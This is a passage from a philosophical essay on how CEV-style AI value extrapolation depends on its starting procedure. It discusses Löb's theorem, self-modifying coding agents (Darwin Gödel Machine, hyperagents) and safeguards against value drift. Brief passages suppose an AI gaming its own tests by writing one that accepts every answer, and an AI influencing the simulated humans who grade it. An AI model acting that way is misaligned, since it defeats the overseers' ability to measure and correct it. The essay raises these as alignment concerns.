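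Whether a fixed part matters depends on what it does. Sleight's interpreter would run a paperclip-making program just as well as a staple-making one, so it has little influence on which one a series of rewrites produces. The runner in CEV is less neutral because it must interpret what people choose. If most people shrug when asked for the next procedure, one runner might treat this as approval of the current procedure and another as permission to try something else. The same people could then end up with different procedures depending on the runner.

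### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Steunebrink also mentioned a possible theoretical hurdle, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Suppose an AI acts only on proofs and sets out to build a successor that is better at finding them. The successor will use the same axioms and will take an action only if it has proved the action safe. The first AI tries to prove that everything the successor does will be safe. It can't check each action in advance, because the cleverer successor will think of new ones.

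The proof looks easy: the successor does only what it has proved to be safe, and whatever it has proved to be safe is safe. But the first AI can't establish the second half. Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form

"if this system can prove S, then S is true."

By Löb's theorem, a formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true" only if it can already prove S. So an AI that reasons within such a system can vouch for a future proof that opening a certain valve is safe only if it can already prove that opening the valve is safe. It can't vouch in advance for all the proofs of a successor that uses the same system.

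The theorem is less surprising when S is an obvious falsehood, such as 0 = 1. Proving "if this system can prove 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" amounts to proving that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem implies that only an inconsistent system can do this, which was another of Gödel's results. So a Gödel machine can't use its own axioms to prove the consistency that Schmidhuber's theorem assumes.

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined what this means for AIs that modify themselves, and called the problem the Löbian obstacle. The AI can avoid it by giving its successor weaker axioms. Let T0 be ordinary arithmetic, let T1 be T0 plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true, and so on. An AI that reasons in T10 can trust a successor that reasons in T9, which can trust one that reasons in T8. But after ten rewrites, the AI reasons in T0 and has no such assumptions left. Starting at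 T1000 would only postpone this, and each generation could prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to let it prove more.

Too much trust also causes problems. Suppose an AI has to press a button on some day, no matter which, and may leave it for tomorrow if it can prove that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed. If every generation trusts the next without restriction, each can reason that tomorrow's AI will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will, so they all leave it and the button never gets pressed. Researchers call this the procrastination paradox. The idealized people have a similar problem if they always ask for whatever procedure wiser versions of themselves would pick.

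The known repairs replace certainty with probability. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that a system can consistently assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities if it is allowed an arbitrarily small error. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that a computer could in principle carry out. In the long run, it learns to defer to its own later probabilities. These results suggest that a reasoner can trust itself if it doesn't insist on proof, but they don't show whether a particular successor will behave safely soon after it starts running.

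### Half of a correction

An agent can also reject its own way of deciding and still pass part of it on. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects. The standard difficult case is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000 in a transparent box. It also puts $1 million in a closed box, but only if it expects the agent to take just that box. The agent then takes either both boxes or only the closed one. The contents are fixed by then, so taking both boxes brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. An agent that follows the causal theory therefore takes both, and usually finds the closed box empty.

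Suppose an AI that follows this theory gets a chance to rewrite its decision rule on Tuesday. It will later face two Newcomb problems. The predictor based its prediction for the first on a scan of the AI on Monday, and will base its prediction for the second on a scan on Wednesday. It is right 99% of the time. The rewrite can affect Wednesday's scan, so the AI compares what each policy would earn in the second problem:

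one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
both boxes: 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

It therefore rewrites itself to take one box in the second problem. But nothing it does on Tuesday can affect Monday's scan, so in the first problem it still expects to gain $1,000 by taking both. The rewritten AI takes both boxes unless the prediction was made after the rewrite, in which case it takes one.

The causal theory doesn't recommend its own use here, since the AI prefers to stop following it. But the replacement treats two otherwise identical problems differently because of when the AI could first edit itself. A second rewrite on Thursday wouldn't remove the difference. On Tuesday, the AI had good reason to make sure its successor would never go back to taking both boxes in the second problem, because a predictor who foresaw the switch on Wednesday would leave the closed box empty. An identical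 AI that could first rewrite itself on Thursday would treat both scans as past and take both boxes in each problem.

Philosophers disagree about whether the AI is wrong to keep taking both boxes when the prediction is in the past. Defenders of causal decision theory think it is right, and that the predictor simply rewards irrationality. Their opponents think the AI should take one box in both problems, so on their view it has corrected only half of its error. An AI that had started with their theory would have taken one box throughout and seen no reason to change. Arbital notes that some people may want agents that don't preserve their own way of thinking, because they imagine causal decision theorists building something a little saner than themselves. The example supports this hope only where the change brings some gain by the old theory's standards.

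Idealized people could make a similarly partial correction. Suppose the first procedure leaves them caring about fairness only because fair people attract allies. They might then adopt a procedure that is scrupulously fair to everyone who could still help or harm them but gives no weight to the dead.

### Replacing proofs with tests

Recent self-modifying systems adopt changes without requiring proofs. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that starts with a single coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write software. The system repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has it modify its own code, tests the new version on programming tasks, and adds successful versions to the archive. The share of tasks solved on Polyglot, a coding benchmark, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

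The agents could rewrite themselves, but they couldn't change the separate, human-written step that turned test results into instructions on what each agent should improve. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that adding another system to improve this step would only start a regress. They instead combined the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes modifications into one program that can edit both. They call such a program a hyperagent.

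They tested it on two tasks besides coding. In the first, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the second, it designed reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated robot learns to move. The table gives median scores over five runs on problems kept out of training.

| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The agent they started from | 0 | 0.060 |
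| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0 | 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to each task | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents that can't edit the modifying part | 0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0 | 0.116 |

Making the modifying part editable clearly helped. The hyperagents' advantage over the version adapted by hand was not statistically significant, but they needed no manual adaptation. The gain in paper review is inflated because the starting agent scored 0 for failing to answer in the required format. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the earlier system.

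Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the programs had become better at improving or only better at these tasks. They moved evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, and froze the modifying part. With 50 attempts, the original modifying part produced a median improvement of zero, while the evolved ones produced substantial improvements. Some had added a permanent memory and a way to track performance, which are useful for almost any task.

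In the main experiments, the system did not revise its language model, its method for choosing which agent to modify next, or the tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a fully self-referential system should be able to change how it selects and evaluates agents, but they report only preliminary work on selection. They don't claim to have shown improvement that accelerates or has no limit.

Of the three, the tests have the most influence on where the process goes. In paper review, an agent's score depends on how often it agrees with the conference's decision, and Zhang and colleagues say that this doesn't measure the quality of a review. A hyperagent could rewrite all its code and keep getting better at predicting conferences' decisions. But if it found a way to recognize good papers that conferences tend to reject, accepting those papers would lower its score. Letting the hyperagent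 revise the tests wouldn't obviously help, because the easiest way to get a perfect score would be to write a test that accepts every answer. To prevent this, the designers would need another standard for judging new tests, and that standard would then be the fixed part.

Related systems differ in what an agent can edit and how the system chooses between agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an agent called SICA edits its entire codebase, and the version that does best on benchmarks becomes the one that modifies the rest. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. If one agent solves 30% of the tasks and its descendants also solve about 30%, while another solves 25% but its descendants solve 40%, this system would choose the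 second agent despite its lower individual score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* adds that, under certain assumptions, perfect knowledge of this clade measure would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine.

Judging a procedure by what it leads to would also work for Fred's five years of study, a procedure that did not endorse itself but led to something better. The Huxley-Gödel Machine can use the benchmark to recognize better descendants, but Fred's designers would first have to decide how to score the man who studied for ten years against the man who spent ten years in the sect.

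### Must something stay unmodified?

Each of these systems has something it cannot revise. Perrier argues that this is because modification is something one thing does to another, so the part that does the modifying must stay unmodified at least until the change is complete. He calls whatever provides this stability a "supplement", a term from the philosopher Jacques Derrida. If a system also modifies its supplement, he argues, nothing unconditional remains to make it the same system from one step to the next.

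His mathematics treats three activities as operations on a system's states. U updates the system, D distinguishes its features, and R produces its description of itself. [U, D] means UD − DU, which is zero if the order of the two operations makes no difference. By his main theorem, if R is built from D and from operations whose order with U doesn't matter, then [U, R] is a sum of terms that each contain [U, D]. So if updating changes how the system distinguishes things, describing it before an update will usually give a different result from describing it afterwards.

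A system with two states, A and B, is enough to show how this works. The update swaps the states. The test multiplies A by 1 and B by −1. Starting from A, a test followed by an update gives B, while an update followed by a test gives −B. If the self-description is just the test, it inherits the mismatch. But if the description applies the test twice, the signs cancel, since (−1) × (−1) = 1, and the order no longer matters. In Perrier's formula, this is

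[U, D²] = [U, D]D + D[U, D] = 0,

because the two terms cancel. He allows for such exceptions and regards them as special cases.

The theorem is correct, and it is essentially the product rule from calculus. Perrier states at the outset, as uncontroversial, that every modification needs something unmodified, but the theorem doesn't prove this. Perrier then defines a supplement as any operation that gives the same result whether it is applied before or after U. Such an operation need not correspond to a part that stays the same. In the example, the operation that replaces either state with an equal mixture of A and B gives the same result before or after the swap, and it meets the formal conditions for the kind of supplement that could secure an identity. Yet the update changes every state the system can actually be in and leaves only an average unchanged.

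He lists the Darwin Gödel Machine among systems whose benchmarks remain fixed and provide a supplement. Later he lists it among systems whose updates can alter their own means of telling features apart, "at the level of policies-under-benchmarks". He needs to explain further how the same benchmarks can both provide outside stability and be revisable. He also claims that strong self-modification is the liar paradox ("this sentence is false") on a larger scale. But in his account, the liar paradox arises when two operations can be done in either order, while his theorem about self-modification describes operations whose order matters. He connects the two by analogy and doesn't derive one from the other.

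The informal premise that every change needs something that stays fixed is still plausible, but it doesn't imply that the same thing stays fixed through every change. Suppose one program rewrites a second on odd days, and the second rewrites the first on even days. One of them is always unmodified while it works, but after a week nothing of either original program may be left. A Gödel machine's hardware might not stay fixed either, since Schmidhuber allows the machine to build new hardware if it can prove that this pays off.

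### From programs to people

The example of the two programs that take turns suggests that CEV could in principle replace everything the designers gave it, including the runner, if it does so in stages. The designers' choices could still shape the result. In the paperclip example, nothing of the original utility function remains after the machine switches to counting staples, but it switched only because the collector's offer scored higher under that function.

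Some of the obstacles come from how programs work. The Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement it can't prove, but people often change their minds without proof. The altruist who picks up the wrong novel doesn't first establish that her present values will approve of the result. People are therefore much less likely than a Gödel machine to stay trapped in a bad starting point, but they are also much easier to lead astray. Löb's theorem similarly doesn't stop people from trusting each other, since they rely on teachers and doctors without proving anything about them. It could become an obstacle if the designers required CEV's AI to prove that each successor was safe before running it. Idealized people might then agree on a better procedure that the AI could never install.

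The problem with causal decision theory doesn't depend on code or proof. The AI corrected its rule only where the old rule implied a benefit, and people who judge a new procedure by their present concerns can do the same. They have one advantage over the AI, because a mistake that one of their concerns would leave in place may conflict with another, as Fred's hatred of Steve did.

The experiments with hyperagents are harder to apply. They show that a system can improve its own method of improvement, and that it may do much better than one whose method stays fixed. Zhang and colleagues could measure this because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on the program's own evaluation of them. Idealized people have no such benchmark, so they would have to judge a new procedure by opinions that the procedure had helped to form.

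## Errors during revision and the safeguards against them

People who judge a new procedure by opinions they formed by following an earlier one may never notice a mistake they made along the way. Having more freedom to change how they think also gives them more ways to make mistakes.

### One person with unlimited time

The most open-ended design comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano. His *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) defines a goal for an AI as the result of an imaginary person's deliberation. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's name for giving an AI a way of finding out what to value instead of a list of values. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precisely specified goal that was "not terrible", meaning that it wouldn't obviously have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't think he had solved the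 problem of controlling AI.

The designers start with scans of one person's brain. They define a mathematical model of her as whatever a search through all possible models would pick to explain the scans, and they place this model in an imaginary environment to deliberate with a computer of unlimited power. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a critical blog post, compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and very hard to compute. Nobody has to run any of it, because the AI only has to form reasonable beliefs about how the deliberation would end. For example, it might work out that the person would reject torture long before it could tell what she would think about extrapolating infants.

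The person deliberating may change almost anything in her environment. In the LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano expected her to start by making an extremely pleasant place to work and creating a community to help her. Its members could be copies of her, copies of other people, or people she finds by simulating worlds like Earth. She could also build minds that deliberate better than she does and leave the question to them. Those minds could then choose CEV or any other procedure.

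After centuries of thought, the deliberators output a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. They have enough computing power to simulate the outside world, including the AI, so they can make the number depend on what the AI does there. If they think it should protect coral reefs, they output a high number when it does and a low one when it doesn't. In effect, they have written a utility function. They could even reserve the highest number for an AI that replaces itself with a different sort of agent.

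The designers therefore fix the person, her environment and the rule that the AI maximizes the number. The deliberators can remove the rule by grading the AI on whether it stops following the rule. They can't undo the choice of person and environment, because that choice determined who is deliberating. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that every simplification in the model of the person is a hidden moral choice. Its author is less charitable and reasons worse when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people's empathy depends partly on their own capacity to suffer, including from hunger. The designers could compromise by letting the person feel hungry but having her eat before she decides anything. They can't tell from the brain scans which of these options is best.

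Some critics think the design avoids the hard part. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that Christiano formalized how to delegate the work of extrapolating values to simulated humans, but not how to do it. This is true, but anyone who wants idealized people to choose their own procedure will see delegating the work as an advantage.

I find another objection from *Formalizing value extrapolation* more worrying. Suppose the designers replaced the brain scans in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can in practice recover the original. The definition would still pick out the same person, but the AI could learn nothing about her from it, not even that she rejects torture. With the real scans it could learn something, but nobody has shown that it would learn enough before it started to act. If it didn't, it might gather resources for its calculations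 and destroy things it would later discover it was supposed to value. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* adds that designs like this one seem to need superhuman power before they can solve their philosophical problems, and that something one doesn't understand is hard to test.

Related designs replace the long deliberation with many short ones. In *Humans consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates what she would do if she had such a machine. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes someone who has a few days to answer each question and can consult a function, J, that supplies answers. The answers she then gives are called R[J]. If R[J] = J, further reflection leaves the answers unchanged, and J counts as her considered judgment.

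At least one such J always exists if J is allowed to answer at random. But if she trusts J on anything difficult, she will agree whether J recommends extrapolating infants along with everyone else or extrapolating infants alone. Both versions of J satisfy the equation, although she hasn't thought about infants in either case.

### Copies and simulated citizens

Carlsmith considers a civilization in which copies of one person argue, vote, bet and trade until they reach a view. He points out that people who recommend such arrangements rarely describe the institutions in detail, and he doubts that anyone could identify the best ones without making value judgments.

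Christiano's AI has to pursue whatever number the civilization produces, whereas Carlsmith thinks each person must choose how much authority to give the conclusions of their hypothetical selves. If his copies became enthusiastic about something monstrous, he could refuse to follow them. This protects him from some of their errors, but it also means their conclusion doesn't settle what he should value.

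In 2023 Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, proposed a procedure closer to existing technology. *A proposal for importing society's values* suggests recording small groups of people as they deliberate about moral questions, training a language model on the recordings, and using it to simulate deliberation on new questions. Leike presented this as a step towards CEV. The simulated citizens can change their minds about the question, but they can't change the format of the discussion or rebuild themselves as better deliberators. They therefore have fewer ways to go wrong than Christiano's person, but they also can't correct a bias in how the model imitates them. For instance, if the recorded groups usually ended in polite agreement, the model might produce polite agreement on questions that would have divided real people.

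OpenAI's later projects mostly consulted real people. In 2023 it funded ten teams to test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, and in 2025 it compared the rules for its models with the opinions of about a thousand people worldwide. None of these projects let simulated citizens decide a model's values.

### Stopping because nothing seems wrong

Each of these processes needs a rule for when to stop. Stuart Armstrong (2015), in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, observes that reflective equilibrium and several proposals for AI share a weakness in this rule. A person who is revising her morality stops when she no longer wants to change it, and this rule doesn't refer to the values she started with. A process that has gone badly wrong can therefore end as a successful one does, with a person who is content. This is another reason why self-ratification is weak evidence.

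Armstrong also argues that random mistakes are more likely to end the process too early than to prolong it. His example is someone who wants to preserve human cultures and cares about individual freedom. Balancing the two is complicated, but if she drops one at any point, the task becomes much easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to come back.

Imagine that Fred has these two values. He wants the way of life on his islands to survive, and he wants every islander to live as he or she likes. The values conflict over fifty practices, such as whether parents may stop a gifted child from leaving to study abroad. Fred tries to settle them one at a time in a way that respects both values. At each step, there is a 2% chance that he gets tired or hears a bad argument and stops caring about one of the values altogether. The remaining conflicts then disappear, and he stops. The chance that he gets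 through all fifty with both values is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If Fred examined a hundred practices instead, his chance of keeping a value would fall to 0.13. The more practices he examines, the more likely he is to lose a value, unless something restores it.

Mistakes would matter less if Fred could recover a value as easily as he lost it. If he kept reflecting, and a lost value also had a 2% chance of returning at each step, he would have both values about half the time in the long run. If the chance of return were only 0.1%, he would have both about 5% of the time. A low chance seems realistic, because once Fred no longer cares about his culture, he has little reason to look for arguments in its favour.

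Fred would even do better on a test of consistency if he made the mistake of giving up on his culture, because he would then have no cases he was unsure about. If he kept both values, he would probably still have some.

But losing a value isn't always a mistake. Fred would be better off without his hatred of Steve, and he thinks so himself. Other cases are harder to judge. One of Armstrong's readers mentions that most Westerners have stopped honouring their ancestors, although the practice was roughly consistent with their other values. Keeping it up took effort, and the ancestors could not object when it lapsed. Some people would see this as progress and others as the kind of loss Armstrong describes.

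Other readers questioned the search for a stopping point. Human values have always changed with circumstances, so perhaps people should decide how they want their values to change rather than where they want them to end up. One suggestion was that the world shouldn't change faster than people's opinions of it do. That would make a sudden loss of values less likely to do damage, but values could still be lost slowly. For example, each generation could honour its ancestors a little less than the one before without the world ever changing faster than people's opinions of it.

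### The order of experiences

Even if no one drops a value by accident, revision can be path-dependent, meaning that its outcome varies with the order of steps or experiences even when all of them eventually occur. Carlsmith gives an example of how chance shapes people's values. A man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. A different partner would have led him to different books. An idealized person has time to read all the books, but the order may still affect which values they end up with.

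Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists. We can add a nurse's memoir that makes altruists immune to the novel but only bores egoists. An altruist who reads the memoir first is still an altruist after reading both, but one who reads the novel first becomes an egoist, and the memoir doesn't change her back. The two readers have the same information and no factual mistakes, but they disagree about what matters, and each can say that the other read the books in the wrong order.

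The person in Christiano's design first discovers that she is in a hypothetical situation. In *Formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano says that this discovery would change his own view of how much people in hypothetical situations matter. She would then approach every later question with a new opinion that she might not have formed if she had considered the other questions first. Another participant feared that her early decisions about the environment would influence all the later ones, and that she might put off the task forever. She could start by creating an attractive companion and end up devoting herself to pleasure.

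The outside AI may also influence the deliberators if they simulate it to grade it, because that may be the easiest way for it to get a high score. A participant in the discussion therefore recommended that they treat it like any other dangerous program and not run it inside their environment until they understood it well enough to resist its influence. They would have to judge for themselves when they had reached that point.

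Carlsmith discusses a form of persuasion that involves no message. People who try a machine that produces bliss might regularly come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because it rewards the brain so strongly. Travel and romantic love also change people's values by being rewarding, so it is hard to say why only the machine should count as a distortion. Somebody who cares about other things can predict that the machine would convert her, but that doesn't settle whether she should try it.

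He also imagines an idea that is somehow wrong but takes over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever precautions they take. All his idealized selves would then agree, so someone who thinks those selves' attitudes determine what is valuable for him would have trouble explaining what had gone wrong.

A civilization of copies could at least try a quarantine, in which ten copies read the novel and ninety do not. When the ten become egoists, the ninety can ask for their reasons. But if those reasons contain whatever made the novel so persuasive, hearing them may be as dangerous as reading it. If the ninety refuse to listen, they will learn little from the experiment. A vote would favour the altruists by ninety to ten, but it would have favoured the egoists if sixty copies had read the novel.

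### Measures of trouble

Yudkowsky proposed three quantities for detecting when an extrapolation has become unreliable, though he called them ad hoc and expected to replace them. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, as when the AI can say only that Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he had one and complain if he didn't. When spread and muddle are too high, a young AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess.

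If the AI extrapolated people reading the two books in both orders, the problem would show up as spread, because some people would become altruists and others egoists. A novel that converts everyone in any order would produce no spread, because the result would be perfectly predictable. Muddle falls when Fred drops one of his conflicting values. In these last two cases, an error improves the measure.

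Distance is a better safeguard, because an altruist wouldn't readily agree with her egoist successor. But a convert to egoism would say that it is obvious in retrospect, and Yudkowsky counts a conclusion of that kind as only a medium distance away. He says that distance depends partly on whether the extrapolation proceeded by "firm steps", so the designers would have to decide whether reading a novel counts as a firm step.

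### Objections count for more than requests

In the same paper, Yudkowsky suggests that the AI should trust distant versions of people more when they object to something than when they ask for something. He wouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake just because our far-future selves wanted it, but he thinks their enthusiasm is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

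To see how such a rule might work, suppose each unit of distance halves the weight of support for a change but takes only a tenth off the weight of objections. If 90% of idealized people want a change and 10% oppose it, the totals at distance 3 are

for: 0.9 × 0.5³ ≈ 0.11
against: 0.1 × 0.9³ ≈ 0.07,

so the change goes ahead. At distance 4 they are about 0.056 and 0.066, and the objectors win.

This rule would help protect people from novel plans. Even if nine in ten idealized people became egoists, they would find it hard to impose a distant and radical plan on everyone else. But the rule favours whatever would happen without the AI. If the plan were to end ageing, a 10% minority could block it and keep everyone growing old. Designers who adopt the rule have to believe that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, or at least that the AI is more likely to be wrong when it acts.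 Yudkowsky soon doubted that the rule belonged in the first procedure.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome before the AI acted on it and could reject it but not change it. By his measure, a single yes-or-no choice gives the judge at most one bit of influence.

Even this much could help. Say there is a 20% chance that the extrapolation has gone wrong, and that the judge rejects 70% of bad outcomes and 10% of good ones. The share of approved outcomes that are bad is then

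(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

The risk falls from 20% to about 8%, though the judge occasionally rejects a good future. But if she rejects only 10% of bad outcomes, the risk among those she approves is still 20%.

Her success rate might well be that low, because she may find the same error as appealing as the idealized people did. Armstrong warns that someone exploring a possible future could become so enamoured of it that she overrides her own objections. A short, dry summary would be safer, but somebody has to decide what to put in it, and she might reject a good future because it sounded strange. If the designers educate her until she understands everything, they have idealized her as well, and she may need a judge of her own. The safeguard works best if an ordinary person can recognize a terrible future without fully understanding it. She seems likely to recognize that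 a world of paperclips is terrible, but much less likely to notice that a future has lost something subtle.

### Staying close and being able to go back

Armstrong also suggests not going too far from the starting point. The designers could limit how much values may change in each round, but the changes can add up. With a limit of one unit per round, fifty rounds can still move people's values fifty units. A limit on the total distance from the start prevents this, but it also prevents large corrections.

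Yudkowsky wanted CEV to make large corrections. He points out that many people can still remember when Black Americans had to ride in the back of the bus, and he wonders which of our own practices will horrify later generations, perhaps keeping chimpanzees in cages or sending children to school. A slave-owning society that built a CEV with a tight limit on corrections might never have been able to abolish slavery.

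In a guest post for the research group Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in current values. The proposal works only if the arguments that change an AI's values improve those values more often than they damage them. The history of slavery gives some support to that assumption for humans, although the people who now judge that history were shaped by it.

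The designers could allow large changes but require that they be reversible, for example by saving a copy of Fred before each round. However, a Fred who has stopped caring about his culture could restore the earlier Fred but wouldn't want to, so someone else would need the power to do it. The AI could wake the saved copy after each round and ask whether he wants to go back. That would restore Fred's concern for his culture, but it would also let a copy saved before he gave up his hatred of Steve demand it back.

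Reversibility also has to cover the AI's actions in the world. If the AI turns the islands into computers while working out whether Fred cares about them, restoring Fred's values won't bring the islands back.

### Keeping values complex

One of Armstrong's readers suggested that a person should never resolve an inconsistency in a way that makes her morality less complex. Armstrong replied that he had proposed something similar in an earlier post, where he required an AI's values to be about as complex as human values. The rule would catch an AI that cares only about paperclips, and it might catch Fred when he gives up on his culture.

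Another reader objected that simpler values can be better. Someone who applies one moral code to people of his own race and another to everyone else simplifies his morality by adopting a single code for all, and the rule would count this against him. The rule might also miss a real loss if something equally complex took its place. For example, Fred could stop caring about his culture and develop an elaborate taste in paperclips without changing the total complexity of his values.

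A rule about complexity is therefore a crude guide to whether people have kept what matters. It would be most useful as an alarm that makes the AI pause when values suddenly become much simpler. Somebody would then have to look at what had disappeared and use their own judgment about whether it was worth keeping.

### Commitments that most people share

All of these safeguards require designers to take a position before the first round, when idealized people can't yet review it. The designers have to give special weight to present people's understanding, the existing state of the world, a particular judge, or the values people started with. People may remove a safeguard in later rounds because of the errors it was meant to catch, but preventing them from removing it makes any mistake in it permanent.

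The designers can reply that some of these positions are hardly controversial. People with very different moral views want a second opinion before they do something they can't undo, and they distrust a plan that nobody can explain. A libertarian and a socialist would both want to be able to stop an AI that had misunderstood them. Even the sect's devotee would presumably want this, since the AI might have misunderstood the founder. A safeguard that so many people would accept for their own reasons doesn't give any one philosophy much of an advantage.

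This is a good defence of having some protection against mistakes, but it is less helpful for deciding how much. Someone who sees ageing as an ongoing catastrophe and someone who thinks mortality gives life its meaning could both accept that objections should count for more than requests, but they would probably disagree about whether 10% of idealized humanity should be able to stop the other 90% from ending ageing.

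## Does dependence on the start amount to a smuggled commitment?

Whoever decides whether 10% of idealized humanity can block an end to ageing takes a side on ageing before the AI has idealized anyone. The charge of smuggled commitments generalizes from choices like this one:

1. CEV can't run without a first procedure, and the designers have to choose it.
2. Where revision ends depends on which procedure they choose.
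3. Reasonable people disagree, for philosophical reasons, about which procedure to choose.
4. So the outcome rests on the designers' contested philosophical views.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second would be false if revision were a contraction, but nobody knows whether revision by real people would be one. Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the potted plant leads to one endpoint, and every procedure that a reasonable person would defend leads to another. The outcome then depends on the start, and people still disagree about which start is best, but their disagreement doesn't affect the outcome. A critic therefore has to find two defensible procedures that lead to different endpoints. Extrapolating infants alone and extrapolating them with everyone else may be such a pair.

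### Whether defensible starts converge

A moral realist, who thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, has reason to expect procedures with different starting points to converge. Surveyors who start from opposite ends of a valley and make different early mistakes can still produce the same map, because they are mapping the same valley. Yudkowsky allowed for this possibility but didn't expect it. He wrote that if some chain of moral reasoning would persuade any human who listened with an open mind, the first procedure would find it and use it in the next round.

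An anti-realist can't appeal to independent facts, but she can point out that humans have similar brains and that many of their disagreements rest on mistakes. One of Carlsmith's readers compares moral disputes to prehistoric hunters disagreeing over whether to tell the time by the sun, hunger or animal behaviour. People now mostly agree on how to measure time, so perhaps in a few million years they will agree on some big questions about value. The comparison helps the realist more, since a hunter who misjudged the time would miss his prey whatever he thought of his method.

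In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are pessimistic about convergence. They assume that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one, and ask whether most people with power would, in reasonably good conditions, discover what makes a future good and want to bring it about. They think present agreement is little evidence that this would happen. Almost everyone values health, but someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied desires matter both value it as a means. Once technology has made everyone healthy, the first may want a life of uniform bliss with hardly any desires in it, and the second may see little value in that. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot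 in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if realism is true, people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs but may not act on them, because the truth could be strange and demanding. On one theory, nobody can believe that stealing is wrong without becoming more reluctant to steal. People might then avoid learning moral truths, as they avoid lectures about how much to give to charity. On the rival theory, they could learn the truth and carry on as before. CEV's AI could get round the avoidance by idealizing people whether or not they want to learn, but its designers would have to decide that people's reluctance to learn doesn't count.

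If realism is false, morality is closer to what people already want, but they have less reason to want the same things. Suppose two people both accept classical utilitarianism, which tells them to produce as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what size and type of brain produces those experiences most efficiently. The possibilities include experiences that no human has ever had. Without facts about the value of these experiences, two people would choose the same one only by a very unlikely coincidence. Idealization procedures also vary, for instance in how far they may take someone from her present views.

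This is a reason to doubt that humans would converge with each other if other minds didn't. If the target is as narrow as Moorhouse and MacAskill think, what humans have in common is not enough to lead them all to it, so something about the world would have to. Perhaps anyone who has a good experience can tell that it is good, but that would presumably lead aliens and AIs to the target too. The Forethought essay therefore treats very broad convergence and almost none as likelier than convergence among humans alone.

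A designer of CEV can reply that she doesn't need the best possible future. Tremlett (2026), in *Better Futures Highlight Week*, invited readers to question Moorhouse, and one made a similar point in the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*. The essay under discussion compares a near-best future to a small, distant island. The reader suggested that if society will probably miss the island anyway, it might do better to improve the ship so that it moves reliably into better waters. Moorhouse hoped both aims would recommend similar actions in practice. He also told another participant that a world with a tiny fraction of the best possible value could still be far better than ours.

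If several endpoints are all that good, it matters less which one people reach. But people may disagree about whether the endpoints are good. In the same thread, Moorhouse contrasts people who want a future with recognizably human values with people who think a great future must have radically different ones. Each group might find the other's future a sad waste. The first group would probably choose a procedure that stops early, and the second would probably let it run longer.

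Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in bargaining between people who don't converge. One group could turn the Milky Way into a comfortable human utopia and leave the other galaxies to a group that wants as much happiness as possible, so that each gets nearly everything it wants. But they add that the result depends on how much power each side has and on what happens if the talks fail, and in CEV the first procedure would settle both.

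### Views that people can remove

Yudkowsky recalls that as soon as he began to think about how to choose an AI's morality, he asked what would happen if the programmers got it wrong. He complains that people who list moral principles for AIs never include an emergency exit. CEV's exit is that "if we scream, the rules change," and if the AI predicts that people will scream later, it changes the rules now. On this reply, designers haven't imposed a view if people can remove it. The designers still have some influence, like the author of a first draft given to a committee, but people can strike out whatever they dislike.

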